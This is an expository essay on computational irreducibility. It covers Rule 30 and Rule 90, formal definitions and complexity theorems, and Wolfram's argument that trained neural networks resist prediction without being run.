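# Computational irreducibility and predicting what a neural network will do without running it

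## What computational irreducibility means and how it applies to a network

A process is computationally irreducible if nobody can find its outcome with substantially less computation than the process itself uses. Stephen Wolfram, a physicist and the founder of the software company Wolfram Research, introduced the idea in the 1980s while studying very simple programs that seemed impossible to predict without running every step. A neural network, the kind of program behind current AI systems, is a long, fixed calculation, and anyone with a copy can learn what it does with an input by running it. Whether anyone can learn this with substantially less computation depends on which part of the behavior they want to know and on how large a reduction counts as substantial.

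### Two automata that start from one black cell

A cellular automaton is a row of cells, each black or white, and a fixed rule that determines the color of each cell in the next row from the colors just above it. Wolfram numbered the 256 simplest rules. Two of them, Rule 90 and Rule 30, look equally simple but behave very differently.

Under Rule 90 a cell is black if exactly one of the two cells diagonally above it is black. From a single black cell, writing 1 for black, the first rows read 1, 101, 10001 and 1010101. Each cell in effect adds the two cells diagonally above it and keeps only whether the sum is odd, and this is the recipe for Pascal's triangle with the even numbers left white. So there is a formula. Number the rows from 0 and let x be a cell's distance to the right of the center. Then, as Wolfram's note *Pascal's triangle and rule 90* explains, the cell in row t at offset x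 is black when the binomial coefficient C(t, (t+x)/2) is odd. (If t + x is itself odd, the cell is white.)

For t = 6 and x = 2, the coefficient is C(6, 4) = 15, which is odd, so the cell is black. We can find this without computing the coefficient, because C(n, k) is odd exactly when every 1 in the binary form of k has a 1 in the same place in n. In binary, 4 is 100 and 6 is 110, so 4 passes the test. The center cell of the same row has the even coefficient C(6, 3) = 20, and 3 fails the test because its binary form, 011, has a 1 in the last place, where 110 has a 0. For a cell in row one million, the test compares two numbers of about twenty binary digits, while filling in the rows one by one would take on the order of a trillion cell updates.

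In Rule 30, a new cell is black in two cases: the cell to its upper left is black and the cells directly above and to the upper right are both white, or the upper-left cell is white and at least one of the other two is black. The rows begin 1, 111, 11001, 1101111, and the column under the starting cell begins 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 1, according to MathWorld's *Rule 30*. Nobody has found a comparable formula for that column. The direct method for finding its nth cell fills in a diamond of cells between the start and the target, which takes a number of steps proportional to n². In October 2019, in *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes*, Wolfram offered $30,000 for answers to three questions about the column, including whether finding its nth cell always takes effort at least proportional to n. He knew of no method whose effort grows as any power of n below 2, and had tried without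 success to train a neural network to find one. All three questions were still open in October 2026, according to Wolfram · Collatz · Mahler's *Rule 30*, an enthusiasts' page that tracks them.

Mathematicians have proved only modest results about the column. If it ever began to repeat, there would be a shortcut for computing it, so ruling out repetition is an obvious early goal. Erica Jen showed in 1986 that no two columns of the pattern can both become periodic, which leaves open whether one of them does. *Finite Configurations Cannot Generate a Constant Trace in Rule 30* (2026) rules out the simplest kind of repetition, a center column that keeps one color forever. A machine with two internal states (no mismatch so far, mismatch found) can carry out the digit test for Rule 90, but *Diagonal Periods and Newton Supports of Rules 30, 86 and 135* (2026) shows that a machine of this type, reading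 the binary digits of n from last to first, would need at least 8,191 states to produce Rule 30's center column. This rules out a very simple digit test, but a clever algorithm could still exist.

A tractable rule and an intractable one can differ by a single term. If p, q and r are the three cells above, Rule 30 computes p + q + r + qr and takes the remainder after dividing by 2. Removing the product qr turns it into Rule 150, for which Wolfram gives a shortcut much like Rule 90's. The number of zeros at the end of n in binary determines the color of the nth cell in the column next to the center.

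### Wolfram's claim

Wolfram dates the explicit concept to 1984, in the historical note on computational irreducibility in *A New Kind of Science*. *Undecidability and Intractability in Theoretical Physics* (1985) gives his argument for it, which is roughly that a predictor can outrun a system if it is capable of more sophisticated computation than the system is. But some physical systems and some cellular automata are universal computers, meaning that they can carry out any computation given a suitable starting state. No predictor is capable of more sophisticated computation than a universal computer, so for such systems "No shortcut is possible."

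*A New Kind of Science*, Wolfram's 2002 book, generalized this. Wolfram wrote that predicting an irreducible system takes "almost as many steps of computation as the evolution of the system itself". Repetitive and nested patterns, such as Rule 90's, are always reducible. Wolfram argued that practically everything else is irreducible, because almost any system whose behavior is not obviously simple performs computations of equivalent sophistication. Wolfram calls this the Principle of Computational Equivalence. It is a conjecture about systems in general and does not prove that any particular system is irreducible. Nobody has shown that Rule 30 is universal, and even universality would guarantee only that some starting states are hard to predict, as Wolfram noted when announcing the prizes. It would not show whether a particular start, such as a single black cell, is one of them.

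A faster computer is not a shortcut, as MathWorld's *Computational Irreducibility* points out, because it performs the same steps in less time. But the definition doesn't specify how many steps count as "almost as many". Zwirn (2023) objects in *Explaining Emergence* that "there is no formula" is too vague unless someone lists the operations a formula may use, and gives a formal definition instead. Zenil, Soler-Toscano and Joosten (2011), in *Empirical Encounters with Computational Irreducibility and Unpredictability*, raise a more basic doubt about whether the claim is that no shortcut exists or only that none is known. For Rule 30, only the weaker claim, that no shortcut is known, has support.

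A process can look computationally irreducible and still have a shortcut. Wolfram gives the example of a ten-color automaton whose rows are the decimal digits of successive powers of 2. The pattern is complicated enough that someone judging by the picture alone could reasonably call it irreducible. Running the automaton to row n takes about n² operations, but repeated squaring computes the same row in about n(log n)³. For example, to compute 2¹³, we write 13 in binary as 1101 and start from 2 for the leading 1. For each further digit, we square the number, then double it if the digit is 1. This gives 2, 8, 64, 8192.

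### Neither randomness nor sensitivity

Rule 30's center column looks random. Wolfram counted 500,025,038 black cells among the first billion, and no statistical test he tried found a significant departure from randomness. But the column is not random in the standard sense used in algorithmic information theory, where data are random when no program shorter than the data reproduces them. A few lines of code reproduce as much of the column as anyone likes, although the time needed to run them seems unavoidable. By contrast, a written record of a billion real coin tosses almost certainly has no short description, yet finding the nth toss takes a single lookup.

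Sensitivity to initial conditions, the mark of chaotic systems, is also different from computational irreducibility. If we repeatedly replace a number x between 0 and 1 with 4x(1−x), two nearby starting values soon lead to unrelated sequences. Yet, as Cook (2013) explains in *exact chaos*, the value after n rounds has a closed form, sin²(2ⁿ arcsin √x₀), where x₀ is the starting value. For x₀ = 0.25 and n = 1, both this formula and the direct calculation 4 × 0.25 × 0.75 give 0.75. Both the sensitivity and the closed form have the same explanation: if we write x as sin²(πu), each round doubles u and drops the whole-number part, which shifts the binary digits of u one place to the left. An error of a billionth in u therefore grows to the size of the whole range in about thirty rounds, but someone who knows u exactly can find its value after n rounds directly, by dropping its first n binary digits.

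So this system is chaotic but has a shortcut. Rule 30, in contrast, is hard to predict even though its starting row, a single black cell, is known exactly, which leaves no measurement error to grow.

### What a network computes

A neural network is a calculation with many adjustable constants, called weights. Training sets the weights, and in ordinary use they stay fixed afterward. The calculation runs in layers, each of which takes a list of numbers, computes weighted sums of them, and applies a simple nonlinear function, such as one that replaces negative results with zero. Running an input through all the layers once is called a forward pass.

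A very small network can compute Rule 90's update. Its inputs, a and b, are each 0 or 1. The first layer computes a + b and a + b − 1, then replaces any negative result with zero to give h₁ and h₂. The second layer outputs h₁ − 2h₂, which is 0 when both inputs are 0, 1 when exactly one of them is 1, and 2 − 2 = 0 when both are 1. Large language models have billions of weights and more elaborate layers, but a forward pass through one is still a fixed sequence of arithmetic.

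If layers only formed weighted sums, we could multiply a hundred of them together in advance and use the single resulting layer instead. Replacing negative numbers with zero prevents this. A loose analogy is the product qr, which prevents us from using the algebra that works for Rule 150. The nonlinear step rules out one obvious shortcut, but others may exist.

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A forward pass takes the text so far and gives a probability for each possible next token. A separate program picks one, adds it to the text, and runs the network again. A reply of a thousand tokens therefore takes about a thousand passes, and each pass after the first needs the token picked after the previous one. The choice usually involves chance, but if the program always picks the most probable token, or fixes its random numbers beforehand, the network and the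 opening text determine the whole reply.

An AI agent adds one more loop. Some of the text the model writes is a command, such as to search the web, run code or edit a file. The surrounding program executes the command, appends the result to the text, and calls the model again. The sequence of actions and results in one attempt at a task is the agent's trajectory. A predictor of the trajectory can face two separate obstacles. The first is missing information about what a web page contains or how the code will behave, which resembles the unknown initial conditions of chaos theory. The second is irreducibility, which means that the predictor would have to do the computing even if it had all of that information.

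### Shortcuts in one sense and not in another

A lamp is off. Someone reads down a list of 1,024 zeros and ones and flips the switch at every 1. Is the lamp on at the end?

As described, the process takes 1,024 steps in sequence. Any method that gets the right answer for every list must read all 1,024 digits, because changing any one digit changes the final state. The total number of operations, called the work, therefore has no shortcut, but the waiting time can be cut sharply. The final state depends only on whether the number of ones is odd, so 512 people can each combine two neighboring digits, 256 people can combine those results in pairs, and so on. This takes ten rounds and 1,023 combinations. The serial depth, the number of steps that must follow one another however many helpers are available, falls from 1,024 to ten, while the work stays almost the same.

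Running Rule 30 directly for n steps takes work that grows as n², but the serial depth grows only as n because all the cells in a row can update at once. For a neural network, work largely determines the electricity bill, and serial depth determines the minimum time to an answer on unlimited hardware. The claim that a network "has no shortcut" could refer to either measure, and evidence about one often doesn't apply to the other.

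How detailed an answer one wants matters just as much. One can predict without any computation that about half of the next million cells in the center column will be black, which is very likely though unproved. Predicting which ones apparently requires the full computation. The first prediction is coarse-grained, meaning that it predicts a summary of the outcome. Israeli and Goldenfeld showed in 2004 that such predictions can succeed even for automata that appear irreducible in detail. They replaced blocks of several cells with single cells and found that some complicated rules then follow simpler, predictable ones. Rule 110, which is a universal computer, is one of these complicated rules. Zenil and colleagues judge that the method does not seem to yield much for Rule 30. The cell's location matters too. Near the right edge of Rule 30's pattern, the diagonals are regular enough that Rowland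 (2006), in *Local Nested Structure in Rule 30*, could compute the outermost 121 of them down to row 2⁴⁰, about a trillion rows, far beyond what anyone could reach by filling in the whole triangle. With a language model, the exact wording of a reply is the fine-grained outcome, while whether the model will refuse a request or get a sum right is a coarse one.

A prediction can also concern many inputs together. Over all possible lists, the lamp ends up on exactly half the time. Knowing this requires no computation, but it doesn't help predict the result for the list on the table. Similarly, if a fair coin decides the color of every cell in Rule 30's starting row, any later cell is black with probability exactly 1/2. A cell in row t depends on at most 2t + 1 starting cells. The leftmost of these can affect it only along the upper-left diagonal, where changing one cell's color always changes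 the next cell's color. Flipping the coin for that starting cell therefore always flips the result, whatever the other coins show. As Wolfram says, it is unclear what this implies for the pattern grown from a single black cell, because that start is one input and the theorem is about a distribution. The counterpart for a network is an error rate over some population of inputs. Running the network on 10,000 randomly drawn inputs estimates this rate with a typical error of at most half a percentage point and takes much less computation than trying every input, but it doesn't establish what the network will do with the next input.

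Finally, a method may fail on the hardest cases and do very well on ordinary ones. If the lamp is rewired so that the first 1 turns it on permanently, a reader who stops at the first 1 needs about two digits on average for a list of coin tosses, but all 1,024 for a list of zeros. This lamp is hard only in the worst case. The original lamp is also hard on average, because with a single random digit still unread, any guess about its final state is right exactly half the time.

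With networks, the distinction applies to the weights as well as the inputs. An engineer could set weights by hand so that each small group of layers computes one row of Rule 30, using circuits like the one above for Rule 90. A method that could predict the output of every possible network with little computation would then have to do the same for Rule 30, for as many rows as the layers allow. But a language model's weights come from training, and a proof about the hand-built network would not apply to them without a further argument that training produces something similar.

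## What can be proved about the absence of shortcuts

Nobody has proved that Rule 30, or any other particular process, is computationally irreducible in the full sense Wolfram intended. Mathematicians have proved weaker statements, including that some problems can't be solved much faster than by the obvious method, and that predicting Rule 110 in drastically fewer sequential steps would disprove a widely believed conjecture. To judge what these results cover, we need a more exact definition of irreducibility than "no shortcut".

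### Two formal definitions

Wolfram's original idea was that the only way to reach the nth state of a system is to go through all the states before it. Zwirn and Delahaye (2011), in *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility*, object that this is too strict, because a trivial change to the computation can avoid those states. Rule 135, for example, is Rule 30 with the two colors exchanged. Starting from a single white cell on a black row, it produces Rule 30's pattern with the colors reversed. A program that runs Rule 135 for n steps and then flips every cell produces row n of Rule 30 without producing rows 1 to n−1. Under the literal definition, this program would make Rule 30 reducible, although it saves no work.

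Zwirn and Delahaye also considered a definition based on speed alone, under which Rule 30 would be irreducible if no program finds row n in fewer than about n² operations. They judged this incomplete because a program could take just as long using an entirely different method, and they wanted irreducibility to rule out any such method.

Their final definition concerns a function f, where f(n) might be the nth row of an automaton. A program counts as an approximation of one that computes and writes down f(1), f(2) and so on up to f(n) if it writes down, in the same order, intermediate results that a helper program can quickly turn into those values. The function is irreducible if every program that computes it works through such an approximation. "Quickly" means, roughly, within the average time that the fastest program for f spends per step. For Rule 30, if no program is faster than running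 it directly, that is about n operations, which is enough to flip the colors of a row. The program that runs Rule 135 therefore counts as an approximation of the one that runs Rule 30. The 2011 version required an even faster helper, but Zwirn (2013), in *Computational Irreducibility and Computational Analogy*, relaxed the limit because writing out a row already takes about n operations.

Because the definition restricts the route a program can take, it also limits the program's speed. If f is irreducible, no program for it can be faster than the best step-by-step enumeration by more than a constant factor. By definition, any program for f passes through near-copies of f(1), f(2) and the rest. We can insert the helper at each stage so that the program writes out the actual values, which multiplies the running time by at most a constant. The modified program is then a step-by-step enumeration,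 so it can't be faster than the best one.

Zwirn calls a function irreducible if the condition holds for infinitely many n, and strongly irreducible if it holds for all n. The weaker definition allows for a function that equals 1 for every even number and runs through the values of an irreducible function on the odd ones. Half of its values are trivial, but it seems like it should still count as irreducible. Both definitions refer to a fastest program, but Manuel Blum proved that some artificial problems have none, because for every program that solves them there is another that is much faster. Zwirn therefore restricts the definitions to functions that have a fastest program.

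No specific function has been proved irreducible. Zwirn and Delahaye listed candidates, including Rule 30, Rule 110 and the decimal digits of 2ⁿ. The digits of 2ⁿ cannot qualify, because the repeated squaring described earlier computes them with far less work than writing out all the earlier powers. In 2023 Zwirn still described the existence of irreducible functions as an open problem.

Gorard (2023), in *A Functorial Perspective on (Multi)computational Irreducibility*, defines irreducibility for a single run instead of a whole function. The definition uses Turing machines, idealized computers that read and write symbols one at a time on a long tape. A run that takes n steps on some input is reducible if another Turing machine gets the same output from that input in fewer than n steps. Gorard then restates this in terms of how step counts combine. If getting from state X to state Y takes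 at least n steps, and getting from Y to Z takes at least m, then the whole computation from X to Z is irreducible when it takes at least n + m.

A clock whose hour hand only moves forward, one hour at a time, violates this condition. Going from 12 to 9 takes nine moves, and going from 9 to 5 takes eight. If these counts added, going from 12 to 5 would take seventeen moves, but it takes five. The difference measures how reducible the journey is.

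Taken literally, Gorard's definition has a serious weakness because, for any one run with a short output, there is a Turing machine that ignores the input, prints the correct answer and stops. Zwirn and Delahaye note the same problem for finite computations in general, which is why they ask for one program that works for every n. The additive picture is useful only if we restrict the moves available to a competing machine, as the clock example does. In Gorard's own illustration, a Turing machine with two states and two colors, only that machine's own transitions are counted.

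### The time hierarchy theorem

The time hierarchy theorem proves, without relying on any unproved assumption, that computers can solve strictly more problems when they have more time. It concerns only speed and sets no condition on how the answer is computed. In the version that Zwirn and Delahaye cite, some problems can be solved in about n²(log n)² steps but not in n², where n is the length of the input. The same holds for other time limits.

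For a given time limit t(n), such as n², the proof constructs a problem D that no fast program can solve. Each input to D is the text of a program, n characters long. To find the right answer, one runs the program on its own text for at most t(n) steps and reverses its yes-or-no answer. If the program hasn't finished by then, the right answer is no. This procedure solves D in t(n) steps, plus a modest overhead for simulating the program and counting its steps.

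Now suppose that somebody writes a program Q that solves D in fewer than t(n) steps, and feeds Q its own text. Q finishes within the limit, so the right answer is by definition the opposite of the one that Q gives. Q is therefore wrong about this input and does not solve D after all. (If Q is fast only on long inputs, its author can pad the text with comments until it is long enough.)

D has no large shortcut, but it was constructed only to defeat shortcuts, and the argument identifies very few inputs on which Q fails. Q could be right about almost everything else, so the theorem is a worst-case result.

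Zwirn and Delahaye show that nobody can speed up a universal machine, which can run any program, by more than a factor of about (log n)², because this would speed up every program it runs, including the one for D. Gorard likewise writes that a diagonal argument proves every Turing-complete computation irreducible. This holds for a universal machine over all its possible inputs but not for each input separately, since the machine can also run a program that only counts to a million and stops. The full guarantee also does not carry over to Rule 110, which needs many steps to imitate one step of a Turing machine, because a faster method could save some of those extra steps.

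### Rule 110 and unlimited processors

The hierarchy theorem concerns the time a single processor needs. For serial depth, the main tool is P-completeness. P is the class of problems that one processor can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than some power of the input's size. NC is the class of problems that processors can solve in parallel when the number of processors grows no faster than some power of the input's size and the number of rounds grows no faster than some power of its logarithm. The lamp problem from the previous section is in NC because the number of rounds it needs grows only with the logarithm of the list's length.

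A problem in P is P-complete if every other problem in P can be translated into it in a way that is easy to divide among processors. A very fast parallel method for one P-complete problem would therefore give a very fast parallel method for every problem in P, and P and NC would be the same class. Most computer scientists believe that the two classes differ, but nobody has proved it.

Predicting t steps of Rule 110 from a given starting row is P-complete, according to *The complexity of small universal Turing machines* (2011). The proof relies on Rule 110's ability to imitate any Turing machine. Matthew Cook (2009), in *A Concrete View of Rule 110 Computation*, describes how to encode the machine and its tape in a starting row, with a central pattern between two repeating ones. Turlough Neary and Damien Woods showed that the imitation needs only polynomially many steps. Researchers had at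 first assumed that it took exponentially many, which would have made it useless for proving P-completeness because a short problem would have translated into an impossibly long one. Rule 110 has two colors, while earlier P-completeness proofs for automata in which each cell depends on its nearest neighbors had needed six and later four.

Like Rule 110, three-dimensional automata in which each cell takes the majority color of its neighborhood are P-complete to predict, as Cristopher Moore proved in 1997. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) relies on Moore for the claim that many automata are inherently serial, and concludes that finding a cell in row N of Rule 110 requires simulating each step in sequence. That conclusion is stronger than the proofs support. Even if P and NC differ, P-completeness excludes only drastic reductions in depth, such as from a million rounds to a few hundred.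 Nothing proved so far rules out a method that predicts t steps in √t rounds, which would take a thousand rounds instead of a million.

An automaton can be P-complete to predict and still allow a large shortcut. *Communication Complexity and Intrinsic Universality in Cellular Automata* (2009) constructs, for any whole number k, a P-complete automaton that takes nᵏ steps to imitate n steps of a Turing machine. With k = 3, the automaton takes a billion steps to do what the Turing machine does in a thousand. Anyone who recognized the encoding could run the Turing machine instead and avoid almost all of the work.

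Similar reasoning, applied to a much smaller class of problems called TC0, gives limits on what a single forward pass can compute. The hierarchy theorem also has a counterpart for long generated texts. Later sections cover both.

### Undecidability is a different obstacle

A question is undecidable if no algorithm answers it correctly in every case, however long it runs. The standard example among automata comes from the Game of Life, which John Conway invented in 1970. It is played on a square grid, where a dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbors are alive, and a live cell survives if two or three are. Zwirn notes that no algorithm can tell for every starting pattern whether it will eventually die out. But the state of a finite pattern after a million steps is decidable, because we can run it for a million steps.

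Irreducibility concerns how much computation it takes to answer such finite questions. Some writers nevertheless merge the two ideas. In *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems* (2006), Israeli and Goldenfeld use a loose definition, about behavior over infinite time, that makes them equivalent. This difference in definition explains why they describe Rule 110 as the only elementary automaton proved to be irreducible, while Zwirn lists it among those for which a proof is missing.

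Undecidability and the absence of shortcuts do not imply each other. A program can always solve the problem D from the hierarchy theorem within a known time, yet D has no large shortcut. The wasteful automaton with k = 3 can simulate a universal machine, so some questions about its long-run behavior are undecidable, but most of its steps are avoidable. A forward pass always ends after a fixed number of operations, so the only question is how much computation it takes to find the answer.

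### A large speed-up on a universal system

The Game of Life is also a universal computer. Even so, Hashlife, a program Bill Gosper published in 1984, can advance many Life patterns by billions of steps with a tiny fraction of the work of direct simulation.

Hashlife uses the fact that no influence in Life travels faster than one cell per step. The contents of an 8-by-8 block therefore determine what its central 4-by-4 square will contain two steps later. Hashlife computes this once and stores the result in a table. When the same block turns up again, anywhere on the grid and at any time, it looks up the result. It uses the results for 8-by-8 blocks to build results for 16-by-16 blocks, which reach four steps ahead, and then for 32-by-32 blocks, which reach eight, so each doubling of the width doubles the number of steps that one lookup can skip.

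How much this saves depends on the pattern. A glider gun, which sends out a small moving shape every 30 steps, keeps producing the same blocks, so each doubling adds only a modest number of new entries to the table. The total work grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of steps. In a disordered pattern few blocks recur, and Hashlife can be slower than direct simulation because maintaining the table takes extra work.

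This is consistent with the hierarchy theorem, which guarantees only that some starting patterns are hard. But it means that knowing a system is universal reveals little about the patterns people actually run on it. For a trained network, the counterpart of a glider gun would be some regularity in the weights or the usual inputs, and an argument from universality can't rule that out.

### Growing families and single cases

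All of these theorems describe how effort grows as a problem gets larger. They have to disregard constant factors, because another theorem shows that such factors can always be reduced. For any Turing machine, there is another that packs many symbols into one and does the same job in, say, a thousandth of the steps, plus the time needed to read the input. A proof of irreducibility in Zwirn and Delahaye's sense would not rule out a thousandfold saving, which in practice would make a large network far cheaper to run.

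Israeli and Goldenfeld found a modest saving of this kind in Rule 110. Many blocks of cells can appear in the starting row but never afterward, so a lookup table for advancing whole blocks at a time can leave them out after the first few steps. For blocks of 21 cells, the reduced table is about 3 percent of the full size. Wolfram calls such savings "superficial reducibility".

The theorems also allow any amount of advance computation for a finite set of cases. Wolfram has published the first billion cells of Rule 30's center column, so finding the 500-millionth now takes one lookup because the full computation has already been done. For this reason, Zenil and colleagues argue that the usual complexity measures don't capture irreducibility for a computation from one fixed start. These measures compare inputs of different lengths, and a single start has only one length.

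A trained network is also a single finite object, and in principle a table could list its output for every input up to a given length. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the table would need about 10⁴⁷ entries just for texts of ten tokens. But preparation can take other forms. Someone might study a network's weights for a month and then predict each of its replies in a fraction of the time the network needs. Neither the hierarchy theorem nor P-completeness rules this out for a particular network.

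### The Rule 30 prize problems

These theorems don't settle Wolfram's three prize questions about Rule 30, because those questions concern a single starting row. All three are still open. Wolfram asked whether the center column ever becomes periodic, whether black and white cells are equally common in it in the long run, and how much effort is needed to find its nth cell.

A proof that the effort of finding the column's nth cell must grow at least in proportion to n would also prove that the column never repeats. If the column eventually repeated, we could find the nth cell with very little effort from the remainder after dividing n by the period. But a proof that the column never repeats would not show that it is hard to predict. A column that was black only in rows 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on would never repeat, yet it would be trivial to predict. Proving that the effort is at least proportional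 to n would also not show that Rule 30 is irreducible in the strict sense, because the direct method takes about n² operations and a much faster method could still exist.

Proofs about Rule 30 are difficult partly because it shares its most useful algebraic property with rules that are easy to predict. In both Rule 30 and Rule 90, changing the upper-left cell always changes the result. If Rule 90 starts with one black cell on each side of the center, the center column stays white forever because its two neighbors always match. From the same start, Rule 30's center column does not stay white. *Finite Configurations Cannot Generate a Constant Trace in Rule 30* points out that an argument using only the shared property therefore cannot distinguish the two rules. The paper's proof uses the way Rule 30 combines the other two cells.

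The regular part of the pattern doesn't help predict the center cell either. The diagonals along the right edge are all periodic, with cycle lengths that are powers of 2, but the cycles get longer toward the middle. According to Wolfram · Collatz · Mahler, the 54th diagonal repeats only after 4,194,304 rows. The center cell of row t lies t diagonals in from the edge, so the center cells of later rows fall on diagonals with longer cycles.

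### Simpler rules at a larger scale

All the results so far concern exact predictions. In *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems* (2004), Israeli and Goldenfeld searched for coarse-grained predictions in all 256 elementary automata. For each automaton, they divided the row into blocks of N cells and looked for a way to label every possible block, usually as black or white, and a new rule that could update the labels using only the labels themselves. Running the original automaton for N steps and then labeling the blocks had to give exactly the same result as labeling the blocks first and running the new rule for one step, whatever the starting row.

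Rule 146 produces a pattern that looks random, but we can predict part of its behavior by grouping cells into blocks of three. Under Rule 146, a cell becomes black if all three cells above it are black, or if exactly one is and that one is at the left or right end. Checking the cases shows that three neighboring black cells can arise only from five neighboring black cells in the row above. Those five can arise only from seven in the row before, and those seven only from nine. So if we label a block black when all three of its cells are black, a block is black after three steps exactly when it and both of its neighbors were black at the start. This is Rule 128, which we can predict without running it because black regions shrink steadily from both ends.

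The prediction is exact but covers little of the automaton's behavior. In a random starting row, one block in eight is all black. After three steps of Rule 146 the proportion is one in 512, and after six it is one in 32,768. The coarse picture soon turns white, while the seemingly random activity continues in the individual cells.

Israeli and Goldenfeld found labelings of this general kind for 240 of the 256 rules, including rules that Wolfram considers irreducible, but some of these labelings predict almost nothing. Under Rule 110, for example, the block 01010 can appear only in the starting row. If we label that block 1 and every other block 0, all labels are 0 after the start, and the coarse rule is Rule 0, which turns every cell white. It predicts only that 01010 will not occur after the starting row. Song and Grochow (2020), in *An Improved Algorithm for Coarse-Graining Cellular Automata*,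 observe that every nontrivial reduction to Rule 0 amounts to finding a block that never occurs.

In their 2006 paper, Israeli and Goldenfeld conceded that the Rule 110 example was trivial and offered a better one. Jürgen Albert and Karel Culik had designed a 14-color automaton that can imitate every other cellular automaton. Their design leaves part of the rule table open. If a cell keeps its color in those open cases, blocks of two cells follow a coarse four-color rule under which nothing ever changes. The coarse colors track three kinds of persistent structure in the original automaton and ignore the rest, so the coarse rule gives a limited but nontrivial prediction about a universal system. Israeli and Goldenfeld conclude that irreducibility is a poor measure of a physical system's complexity, since physicists rarely want every detail.

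The 16 rules for which the original search found no reduction are Rules 30, 45, 106 and 154 and their variants, which exchange left and right, black and white, or both. That search covered every black-and-white labeling only for blocks of up to four cells, because the number of possible labelings grows so quickly with block size, reaching about 3.4 × 10³⁸ for blocks of seven cells. Song and Grochow wrote a program that abandons a partial labeling as soon as it leads to a contradiction, and they used it to search all blocks of up to seven cells on a laptop. They found 56 new reductions of one elementary rule to another, but none for any of the 16.

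Israeli and Goldenfeld suspected that these failures came from limited computing power. They had sampled thousands of random automata and found that, as blocks get larger, nearly all have some block that never occurs, which is enough for a reduction to Rule 0. But Rule 30 has no such block at any size. We can construct a row that leads to any given block by choosing the row's last two cells freely and working leftward. At each position, exactly one color for the upper-left cell gives the required result. The same argument, or its mirror image, applies to all 16 resistant rules. If Rule 30 has a simpler large-scale description of this kind, it must be more informative than Rule 110's. Song and Grochow note that nobody has a method for proving that no such description exists.

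## Wolfram's argument that trained networks are irreducible

Wolfram argued in his August 2024 essay *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?* that training usually does not produce networks with shortcuts, a question these theorems leave open. His evidence comes from systems much simpler than real neural networks, so he could draw every step they take.

Wolfram started with an ordinary network of about 100 weights and trained it to compute a step-like function of one number. It learned the function almost exactly, but he could make little sense of the values inside it. He then cut connections until each unit took input from at most two others, and the network could still learn the function. Finally, he replaced each weight, which can take any value, with a choice between two options.

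### Training a grid of simple rules

Wolfram calls the result a rule array. It works like a cellular automaton, except that each cell in each row follows its own rule, chosen from a set of two, and these choices serve as the weights.

In his first example, the two options are Rule 4 and Rule 146. Under Rule 4, a cell is black only if the cell directly above it is black and that cell's two neighbors are white, so a lone black cell continues straight down forever. Under Rule 146, the cell below a lone black cell turns white and the cells to its lower left and lower right turn black.

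The first task was to find an array in which the pattern grown from one black cell survives for exactly 50 steps. To train the array, a program picks one position at random, switches its rule, and runs the array again. It keeps the change unless the lifetime has moved further from 50. The lifetime goes for long stretches without improving, then jumps. Wolfram's runs reached 50, and different random choices led to different arrays. A few of these were simple, but most produced an intricate pattern that happened to die out after exactly 50 steps.

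A much simpler solution uses Rule 4 everywhere in the grid except for a single Rule 146 cell, placed directly under the black cell in the row where the pattern should end. The black cell continues downward until it reaches that position and turns white. Its neighbors follow Rule 4, so they stay white too. Wolfram notes that this one Rule 146 cell is enough, and that random mutation normally fails to find this solution.

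The second task was to compute the step-like function. The position of a single black cell in the top row represented x, and the position of a black cell in the bottom row represented f(x). The program summed the errors over a set of examples and kept any mutation that did not increase the total. After 50,000 mutations, the array came close to computing the function. Other runs nearly always succeeded too, and again Wolfram could not identify a mechanism.

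Wolfram got similar results with other designs. In one, every unit takes a majority vote of its inputs, and each connection either passes a value on or flips it. After 1,000 mutations this network made no errors on the function, but its settings still looked random. In another, each cell computes either AND or XOR of two cells above it. Wolfram built one of these arrays by hand to compute Rule 30's update, using the formula p + q + r + qr, so that a reader can follow each operation. Mutation found considerably smaller arrays, but he could not see how they worked.

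### From the grids to the general claim

Wolfram draws a conclusion about machine learning in general. Laid out as premises, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Almost any program whose behavior is not obviously simple is computationally irreducible. (This is his Principle of Computational Equivalence.)
2. Training judges candidates only by their results, so it has no tendency to pick out the rare programs that people can understand.
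3. A trained network is therefore typically irreducible.
4. Restricting training to reducible programs would exclude most of what makes it succeed.
5. So there is a trade-off, in which a more powerful system is a less predictable one.

Wolfram compares training to building a wall from stones that happen to be lying around, rather than from bricks shaped to fit. The only explanation for the wall's particular pattern is which stones were available. He still held this view in an interview for *Stephen Wolfram told me the universe's source code*, a Natural20 newsletter, where he described neural networks as "mining the computational universe for lumps of irreducibility."

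Wolfram also thinks irreducibility helps training succeed, because complicated behavior is varied enough that a random change will eventually offer a way out of a dead end. When he replaced random mutations with the best available change at every step, training on the step-like function quickly got stuck.

As an exception, Wolfram wrote in *Can AI Solve Science?* (March 2024) that every irreducible system contains infinitely many "pockets of computational reducibility", aspects of its behavior that someone can work out with limited effort. Nobody can follow every molecule in a gas, but its pressure obeys a simple law. The smooth curves that describe a large network's progress during training may be another example. But some pockets may not be useful, such as the coarse rule for Rule 110 that predicts only the absence of the block 01010.

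The same essay includes an experiment on finding such pockets. Wolfram trained a network with 59 layers and about 800,000 weights on 32 million examples of a cellular automaton's evolution, then had it continue patterns. The network got the simple regions right but was only vaguely right in the complicated ones, where small errors made its later predictions worse.

### Hard to explain is not the same as hard to predict

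Wolfram's pictures are good evidence that the trained arrays are hard to explain, but much weaker evidence that they are hard to predict. The behavior he trained them on is easy to predict. If an array has passed training on the first task, its pattern lasts 50 steps. The second task has only one input of the trained kind for each position in the top row. For a grid 40 cells wide and 40 rows deep, each run takes 1,600 cell updates, but after 40 runs we can list all the answers and never run it again. Because f is a step function, we could also write down where the steps are. The arrays that compute Rule 30's update have eight possible inputs, so a table with eight entries can replace them.

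Rule 30 has the opposite combination, since its mechanism fits in one sentence but nobody knows an efficient way to predict its center column. An unexplained system can therefore be easier to predict than a fully explained one, so premise 3 doesn't follow from a failure to find a mechanism.

Wolfram has better evidence for inputs outside the training set. He ran the function array on every possible top row, including rows with many black cells. The most common result was a blank bottom row, followed in frequency by the two trained answers, 0 and 1, and then by both answers at once. The number of black cells in the top row was a poor predictor of which result would follow, and small changes to that row could alter the result. Wolfram knew of no shortcut for these inputs, but he did not show that none exists. He wrote only that training ends up using "what we can expect to be computationally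 irreducible processes", and this expectation comes from the principle in premise 1, which is a conjecture.

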